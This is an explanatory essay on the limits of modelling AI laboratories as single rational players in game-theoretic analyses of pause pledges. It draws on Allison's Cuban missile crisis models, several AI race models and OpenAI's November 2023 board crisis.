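# Limits of modelling AI laboratories as single rational players: what happens to predictions about pause commitments

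## Why analysts treat an AI company as a single player

A frontier AI laboratory is a company or division that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known outside China. Training such a model takes so much computing power and money that the group is small, and its members watch one another closely. Since 2023 many researchers, some of them inside these companies, have argued that development should slow down until people know how to keep the models under control. Some laboratories have publicly promised to stop development under certain conditions.

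Analysts usually use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to predict whether a pause commitment would survive competition. Models of the AI race mostly treat each laboratory as one player that knows its goals and chooses the best way to achieve them. Political scientists call such a player a unitary rational actor. A plainer name for this approach is the "single-player model", though the game has several players. People within a real laboratory want different things, so a prediction that is correct for the imagined player can be wrong for the company.

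### Promises to pause

A pause commitment, or pause pledge, is a public promise to stop or delay training or releasing AI models under stated conditions. A company that only delays a release can still use the model internally, while one that stops training gives up capability as well as revenue.

An unconditional pledge commits a company to pause regardless of what its rivals do, though the pause may begin only after a trigger, such as a model failing a danger test. The best-known request for an unconditional pause came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The letter asked for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4 and drew over 30,000 signatures (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

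A conditional pledge holds only if rivals do the same or meet a stated standard. A pledge with an escape clause commits the company to stop but names circumstances in which it may carry on, for instance if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. On paper, a company with a conditional pledge keeps going until others act, while one with an escape clause stops and must justify starting again. If the escape clause is loosely worded, most of that difference disappears.

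People doubt AI companies' promises to pause partly because a company can usually rewrite its own pledge. The doubt became pressing in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from September of that year, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement on the subject in July. Yet each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, so outsiders may remain unsure whether any of the four will slow down.

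### Three assumptions in one

Fudenberg and Koh ask when "self-interested, profit-maximizing firms" would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster matters to them only because it ends both firms' profits. This is one of the clearest examples of modelling an AI company as a single player, an approach that combines three assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

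Treating a laboratory as a single player assumes that it has one decision-maker with stable preferences, so whoever makes a promise also decides whether to keep it. In a company, these may be different people. For example, a chief executive may announce a pause, and then the board changes, investors withhold money, or half the research staff threatens to leave. Coalition theories drop this assumption and treat the firm as an alliance whose members bargain over what it will do. Theories of ratification, which grew out of the study of diplomacy, deal with the consent a leader needs from insiders to carry out a promise made to outsiders. Both allow for a leader who makes a sincere promise but cannot keep it, and for one who wants to drop a pledge but is prevented by the staff.

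Analysts also make assumptions about what the player wants. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome, and game theory doesn't specify what players should value. Race modellers generally assume they value profit, power and the avoidance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues, whose players are states, list survival, prosperity and position in the international system. Theories of mission, ideology and prestige use other motives, as when a researcher accepts lower pay to work on a cause, an executive turns down a contract on principle, or a team wants to be first to a famous result. A company with these motives can still be modelled as a single player, though it is harder to predict. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they took the losses of the rest of society into account.

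The last assumption is that the player maximises, meaning that it compares its options and takes the one with the highest expected value. Richard Cyert and James March, building on Herbert Simon's work on decision-making, developed the behavioural theory of the firm, which starts from the observation that organisations rarely do this. They follow routines, look for alternatives when something has gone wrong, look first near the symptom, and settle for a result that is good enough. A laboratory that works like this might pause because of an embarrassing incident last month, not because its estimate of the risk of catastrophe crossed some threshold. It might equally start a training run because the run was scheduled.

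### Allison's three models of the missile crisis

The classic criticism of single-player models comes from the study of nuclear war. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962 in three different ways. The paper became a journal article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

Allison's first explanation treats the nation as a rational actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what each option would bring. Most historians and newspaper readers use this explanation without noticing. It explains fairly well why a blockade of Cuba was appealing. President Kennedy's advisers considered six kinds of response, from doing nothing to invading, and the blockade was a middle course between inaction and attack. It left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and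 any fighting would be at sea near the United States, where the American navy was strongest.

The single-player model cannot explain when the Americans found the missiles. On 4 October officials approved a U-2 spy flight over western Cuba, where evidence suggested the missiles were, but the successful flight did not take place until 14 October. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky options such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilot should fly the plane. No strategist would have chosen a ten-day delay in the face of a suspected nuclear threat. Allison's organisational process model easily explains the delay. It treats a government as a loose alliance of organisations, each with its own territory and standard procedures, whose output often looks like a decision from outside. The timing mattered, because Kennedy thought that he and his advisers would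 probably have chosen less prudently if the pictures had come later.

The bureaucratic politics model treats policy as the result of bargaining among the people at the top. Its strongest evidence is that President Kennedy changed his mind. He at first wanted an air strike, but by the second evening the advisers he trusted most had come to support a blockade: Robert McNamara, the defence secretary; Robert Kennedy, his brother; and Theodore Sorensen, his closest aide. The strike's supporters included the military chiefs and the director of the CIA, and in Allison's telling, who they were mattered more than how well they argued. A mistake also contributed, as the Air Force would not vouch for a small, precise strike because it had classed the missiles as mobile, when moving one turned out to take six days.

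These models only partly match the three assumptions. The organisational process model assumes neither a single decision-maker nor maximising. In the bureaucratic politics model, individuals act purposefully but do not together amount to a single player. Neither model deals much with ideology or prestige as goals in their own right, so that part of the critique has to come from elsewhere. Allison took much of the organisational process model from Simon and from Cyert and March, who had been studying businesses, so applying it to AI companies returns it to its original subject.

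The choice of model affects forecasts of a pause. A rational actor becomes less likely to race as racing becomes more dangerous. In the organisational process model, the best forecast of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today, and Allison adds that organisations continue programmes well past the point where the costs exceed the benefits. Under this model, a laboratory halfway through a training run would tend to finish it, even if a fresh calculation favoured stopping.

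Allison also identified the worst flaw in how analysts use the rational-actor model, which is that they infer the goal from the act. If a nation did something, they assume it had an aim that the act served best. An analyst who reasoned this way about AI companies would conclude from a broken pledge that the company values profit and from a kept one that it values safety, so no behaviour could count against the model. Restricting payoffs to profit, power and avoided disaster makes the model falsifiable. Anyone who wants to add ideology to the list therefore needs evidence of that ideology beyond the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

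Stories about factions are just as open to this problem, since some faction will have wanted whatever happened. They are also hard to document. Allison conceded that documents rarely record the bargaining, each participant knows only a small piece of it, and memories are soon distorted. Historians have also doubted the results. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed Allison and Philip Zelikow's 1999 revised edition and judged that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. The three models are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving what happened.

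### Who gains and who loses

The best-known line in Allison's paper is "Where you stand depends on where you sit." The main roles in and around an AI laboratory are as follows.

| Group | What a pause costs them | What a pause gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Their lead over rivals, revenue, standing with investors | A smaller chance of presiding over a disaster; a reputation for keeping their word |
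| Directors | A fight with management or shareholders; blame for lost value | Proof of having done their duty, above all where the company's charter puts a mission beside profit |
| Investors | Later revenue, a lower valuation, a longer wait to sell | Some protection against a disaster that would wipe out their stake |
| Research staff | Share value, stalled projects, the chance to be first | Time for work that deadlines crowd out; relief, for those who fear the technology |
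| Safety staff | Share value; newer models to study | Time to test, and more say over what happens next |
| Cloud and chip partners | Sales of computing power and hardware | Very little, unless other customers are queuing for the capacity |
| Government customers | Earlier access to stronger tools; confidence that foreign rivals are behind | Better-tested systems |

A person's role only partly predicts what they will favour. Allison acknowledged that people bring baggage to their jobs, and the same person or company can belong to two groups at once. A safety researcher may hold a large block of shares, and a cloud company may own part of the laboratory it supplies. The groups differ in their powers as well as their stakes. Directors can usually dismiss a chief executive, investors can refuse to put in more money, and staff can resign. A chip supplier has no vote on a pause, but it can send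 its next shipment to a competitor.

In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers cited both commercial pressures and leaders' convictions when discussing whether laboratories would release models able to automate AI research or keep them for internal use. Several of their reasons for release fit a race model: companies that have spent heavily on research must sell products, and competition forces developers to release what their rivals are deploying. "Holding a model back is expensive," as one put it. Participants also raised factors outside such a model. Some leaders deeply value openness, which may shape their decisions, and a laboratory inside a large technology company might have more freedom to hold back than a small company or a non-profit. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, and keeping a finished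 model in-house is a much milder step than halting training.

A single-player model effectively reduces the whole table to one number. This does no harm when all the rows agree, or when one person controls the company and the other rows hardly matter. But when the rows disagree, the number doesn't show whose consent the pause requires, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

### Why modellers simplify anyway

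Several race modellers have acknowledged this in writing. Roussel and colleagues write in their list of limitations, "We treat nations themselves as rational actors." They add that policy actually comes out of "countless nested games" among people within each nation. For example, the American ruling party must win an election every four years and may take short-term decisions that contradict the country's long-term interest. In a model of states, an AI company is already one of the nested actors, and the people within it play games of their own. A chief executive who needs to close a funding round soon is under much the same short-term pressure as a party facing an election.

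Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, acknowledge "multiple, overlapping races among states, firms, and researchers", each with distinct incentives, but model only two countries. They leave out firms' tactics, assuming that countries guide them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes only that the real race may have more than two players, including private companies, which does not address divisions within each player. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay of August 2026, takes the simplification furthest. It uses the same payoff table for the United States and China as for Anthropic and OpenAI, and excludes "messy politics, personalities" from the argument in a parenthesis.

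Analysts have decent reasons for treating an AI company as a single player. Roussel and colleagues warn that every added complication can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Abraham and colleagues want a few parameters that policymakers on all sides can accept, to separate the risks of the technology from the risks that bad incentives create. A simple model can also show that things can go badly even if nobody is foolish or wicked. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. Some economists would add that competition forces firms to behave like maximisers, even if their managers don't see themselves that way.

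Analysts also treat an AI company as a single player because they can see little of what happens inside it. Allison compared the analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. That viewer will naturally assume there is one player on each side, and might suspect a committee only after several games. Anyone who follows AI companies through their model releases and blog posts is in the same position.

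Fudenberg and Koh's choice is also attractive because it looks cautious. If even firms that care only about profit would sometimes pause, then firms that also care about humanity should pause more readily. This reasoning holds for payoffs but not for the assumption of a single decision-maker. A company whose leader sincerely wants to pause may contain enough people able to block the pause, and in that case the model of a selfish but united firm is too optimistic.

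## What race models predict about keeping a pause pledge

In a race model, a promise to pause does not by itself bind a laboratory. The laboratory keeps the promise if pausing is still its best choice when the time comes, and otherwise breaks it. Predicting whether it will keep the promise therefore requires working out when pausing would be its best choice.

### A game between two laboratories

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models two laboratories that each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI or to pause. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W. Losing is worth −W, because the winner takes its gain from the loser. If either laboratory builds, catastrophe happens with probability p and is worth −D to both. If neither builds, both get zero, and if both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

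Take a laboratory whose rival pauses. If it builds, it gains W with probability 1 − p and suffers D with probability p, so it can expect (1 − p)W − pD. If it pauses, it gets zero. Pausing is better when pD is larger than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and D = 9), the threshold is 10%. It falls to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad and rises to 50% if W and D are equal. Anything that makes coming first more attractive, including prestige, raises W and therefore the threshold. With D at 9, doubling W to 2 raises the threshold from 10% to 18%.

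Now suppose the rival builds. If the laboratory builds too, its payoff is −pD, because its chances of winning and losing cancel out. If it pauses, its payoff is −(1 − p)W − pD. The danger is the same either way because the rival is building, so pausing only guarantees that the laboratory loses the race. Building is therefore better whenever p is below 100%.

With W = 1 and D = 9, one laboratory's expected payoffs are:

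| Choices | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses, the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other player does, each does better by building, yet both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this kind of game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950.

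At 20%, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if not. A stag hunt has two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no player would do better by changing only their own choice. Here the equilibria are a mutual pause and a mutual race, and both players prefer the pause.

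Passing the threshold makes a mutual pause stable once both laboratories have paused, but it doesn't ensure that they will pause. A laboratory that is unsure what its rival will do has to weigh the benefit of a joint pause against the risk of pausing alone. With these payoffs, pausing is the better choice only if the laboratory puts the chance that its rival will pause above (1 − p)W / (pD). That level is 44% when p is 20%, 90% when p is 11%, and 100% when p is exactly at the threshold.

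People who call the race unstoppable often stress how terrible losing would be. The essay correctly notes that the loser's payoff does not appear in the threshold, but that payoff does affect how much trust a pause requires. If losing were worth −3 instead of −1, a laboratory that put p at 20% would need to be 62% confident that its rival would pause, up from 44%. The fear of losing can therefore keep two laboratories racing even when both would be better off if both paused.

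The numbers are also very uncertain. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, which is at or above the threshold when D = 9. One reader objected that victory might be as good as catastrophe is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the universe for its own ends. In that case, 10% would be far below the threshold.

Public statements don't settle which game the laboratories are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers fit a stag hunt, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone prefers a mutual pause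 to a mutual race and would still break the pause.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND arrive at the same two possible games using a different model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Arriving first is worth A, arriving second is worth B, and any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by c because it adds risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game with two equilibria, like the stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the threshold between the two games is c = 1.2.

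Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat of a future race can keep both sides developing carefully, provided that doing so gives them better results in the meantime than if both accelerated. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. A pledge's survival through several quiet years may therefore be weak evidence that it will last until AGI is developed.

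Like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* may race even at an expected loss, under conditions the paper calls a "suicide region". A winner-takes-all prize removes the value of waiting, because the rival may move first. The region disappears if each player is liable for 2D, the combined cost of ruin to both players, though it is hard to see who would collect the payment.

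### How a lead pays for caution

Unlike the players so far, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which became the standard model of corner-cutting in an AI race, differ in capability. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

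A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on what the runner-up would do. Suppose the leader is ahead by a margin Δ and picks safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so its chance of a good outcome is also just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies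 to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.4 supports a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

Lowering enmity has the same effect as lengthening the lead. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every competitor values as highly as its own success, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a lead of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.8.

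This model covers safety levels rather than pauses, so applying it to pledges requires treating a promise to stop until an AI system passes certain tests as a commitment to a fixed s, whatever the lead turns out to be. A laboratory that promised s = 0.8 when it was 0.4 ahead can keep the promise without losing the race. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, the runner-up can profitably overtake it, and the leader must either break the promise or give up first place.

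*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) expresses the same limit in months. In its baseline, the follower is six months behind, and the leader can pause for about twelve months before the follower overtakes it. The twelve-month figure depends mostly on how fast the follower is assumed to catch up, so it illustrates the mechanism and shouldn't serve as a forecast.

Roussel and colleagues consider both the size of the lead and how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be. In their model, two states can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk. When the states are nearly level and think losing control would do little harm, both race. If they think it would do more harm, a mutual pause becomes stable as long as each trusts the other. If they think the harm would be very great, both pause whether or not they trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses but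 the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake a responsible opponent. A laboratory with no lead may therefore be the most tempted to break a mutual pause.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A laboratory can also slow down without stopping, as Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can choose any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a probability of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

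A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Profits grow at α − β if both firms advance at full speed, and at g(α − β), with no hazard, if both keep pace with the safety threshold. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth but exposes the firms to the hazard.

Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, so g = 0.5, and α − β is 0.04 a year. Racing then adds two percentage points to annual profit growth. Joint pacing is better for both firms if the effective hazard exceeds 2% a year. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. At a discount rate of 12%, pacing is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.02), or 10 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 11.1 times current annual profit at an effective hazard of 1%, 10 times at 2%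 and 9.1 times at 3%.

This comparison shows which future the two firms would choose if they could sign a binding contract. Whether they would stick to it without a contract is a separate question, and Fudenberg and Koh answer it by looking for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. They find three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing from a level start is not.
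- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The lower cutoff has the same formula as the contract comparison because a firm that breaks away from a level start does at least as well as it would in a joint race. If a joint race is worth more than joint pacing, the firm therefore gains by breaking away. The upper cutoff depends only on α because a firm that slows against a rival that always races gives up its own growth while the rival's progress continues. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, the cutoffs are 2% and 5% a year. Between them, the firms are in much the same position as the stag hunters.

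Above 5%, a leader gains by slowing to the safe pace for a while even if its rival never slows, because the rival needs time to catch up and neither firm is above the threshold until it does. This gain cannot arise in the simple build-or-pause game, where a rival that builds creates the whole danger immediately.

A narrow lead is also less of a problem here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader close enough to the safety threshold waits while the follower races to catch up, and then the two advance side by side. Waiting is less attractive to the leader if the follower is slower, because the leader has a bigger advantage to give up. Close competitors can therefore find it easier to keep a mutual pledge, at least if the danger is high enough and they can observe each other.

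### The price of pausing alone

Most promises by AI companies have bound only the company that made them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a laboratory would resist slowing down on its own. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan sets the length of the race at 18 months and the chance of catastrophe at 75% if all three laboratories race. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

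The gap comes from what each laboratory counts when it considers another month of delay. The industry as a whole should accept the month if it cuts cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A single laboratory would accept it only if the cut exceeded 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points. The other 7.5 points come from competition for commercial leadership, which a laboratory is less likely to win if it arrives later. Many delays would therefore benefit the three companies as a group even though none of them would choose to delay alone.

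Gan concludes that laboratories would break a voluntary pledge to move at the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. If one laboratory did keep the pledge, its rivals would slow only part of the way to that pace. The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties, so in the model it does not slow the race.

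Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, and the hurdle of 8.3 follows from that choice. The more robust finding is that impatience and shared danger alone could not produce such a fast race, because without the commercial contest the same laboratories would spend 0.33% of their computing power on research.

Pausing also lowers a firm's own profit in these models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, a firm that stops for a year while its rival races loses about 6% of its annual profit. If it had raced too, its profit would have risen by about 4%.

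But both models leave out ways a pause could make or save money. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development is free, so a laboratory saves no money by stopping it. Gan's laboratories can move computing power from research to customers, but their payoffs don't include the revenue. A real company that halts a training run frees many expensive chips, which it can use to serve customers. A pause is therefore much less certain to lower short-run profits than the models suggest.

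### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that laboratories behave worse when they can see what their rivals are doing, though the reverse seems more natural. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if everything is public.

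A team that can't tell whether the race is close has to choose its precautions for the average case. If it knows that a rival is just behind, it has more reason to cut safety, because a small cut may decide the race. In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than skill. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

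Fudenberg and Koh favour openness in their September paper. If rivals can see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, some time after building it, the firm can race secretly and build a lead before they can respond. With g = 0.5, a six-month lag lets it gain as much ground as three months of racing at full speed. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, joint pacing survives only when the lag is short enough. When the effective hazard is low, no degree of openness can sustain pacing, while at a high effective hazard pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that laboratories could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work.

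The players in these models learn different things, which reduces the apparent conflict between the results. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, and they have no agreement to protect. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is still keeping to the pace, which lets them respond to a breach. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an evaluator who confirms that a laboratory has paused will probably also reveal how far it had got.

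In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't count on a timely response. But with a shorter delay, a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, shortening the delay can first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once the delay is short enough.

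Gan considers the extreme case in which every laboratory immediately publishes its capability findings. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its research adds to, so they all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Laboratories may also share evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting risks. Each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A warning from a competitor looks like an attempt to slow everyone else down. The laboratories also fear losing their place in the race, so they set their thresholds for action very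 high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence can make this worse by undermining trust in everything shared. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check them itself, so they may be easier to believe in a tight race, although they are also harder to act on.

### Six predictions

Together, the models yield six predictions about pause pledges:

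1. Close race: the smaller a laboratory's lead, the likelier it is to break a pause pledge. This comes from Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety, and Roussel and colleagues also find that near-equals tend to race. It applies best to a laboratory pausing alone, since Fudenberg and Koh's level firms can sustain a mutual slowdown.

2. Risk threshold: mutual pausing can sustain itself once the perceived chance of catastrophe passes a threshold. In the two-player game the threshold is W/(W + D). Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh each derive a version of it. The prediction says that a pause can last, and leaves open whether anyone will start one.

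3. Cheap pledge: a laboratory drops a unilateral pledge that nobody enforces when the pledge begins to bind. In the two-player game, building is always the better reply to a rival that builds, and Gan's laboratories gain by leaving the common pace. A company that kept such a promise at real cost, while its rivals raced on, would be strong evidence against the prediction. Fudenberg and Koh allow an exception for a leader that slows down briefly when the danger is very high.

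4. Costly pause: pausing lowers the profit or market value of the laboratory that pauses. Fudenberg and Koh build this into their profit function, and in Gan's model a late arrival has worse odds of winning the commercial prize. Neither model counts the money or the computing power that a pause frees.

5. Visibility: whether restraint holds depends on how well rivals can see each other's progress. The models disagree about the direction. Visibility supports pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, usually raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, and can do either in *Racing to Ruin*. A case can therefore show that visibility mattered without confirming the models as a group.

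6. Insides do not matter: who runs, staffs or owns a laboratory changes nothing unless it changes the external payoffs. No model proves this. It follows from giving each player a single set of payoffs. A new chief executive who hated a competitor more than the last one did could raise e in Armstrong's formula, and the prediction would survive. It would fail if two laboratories with the same lead, the same rivals and the same view of the danger treated their pledges differently because different people had to agree.

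## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023: who decides inside a laboratory

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. This is the best-documented case of a laboratory's directors acting against the wishes of its staff and investors. A board that ordered a costly pause might face similar opposition, although this dispute wasn't about a pause.

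A single-player model explains Altman's reinstatement well. OpenAI needed its researchers, Microsoft's computing power and new capital, and dismissing Altman put all three at risk. A company trying to maximise its value would have reversed the decision quickly, as OpenAI did. On this account, inexperienced directors made a mistake and commercial pressure corrected it, leaving OpenAI with much the same rivals, products and plans as the week before.

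Much of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the case, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

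### Five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive or remove a fellow director without warning. Microsoft, the largest investor, could veto changes to the company's structure but had no seat on the board.

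Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said it wasn't feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which made it feasible. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, with screenshots mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. At the trial, he confirmed that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026).

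The board by then had six members: Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The last four all voted to dismiss Altman. They told Murati on Thursday evening that she would be interim chief executive, and told Altman of his dismissal at noon on Friday. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before that. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the directors' stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. They also removed Brockman from the board, and within hours he and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, had quit the company.

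Altman disputes the charge. He testified that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

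On Saturday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him, ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, or some $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

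Sutskever said in his deposition that over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He opposed it, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled that OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, and that Toner replied, in effect, that allowing this could be consistent with the mission.

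On Sunday the directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that he had feared a mass departure. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

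On Monday, 745 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

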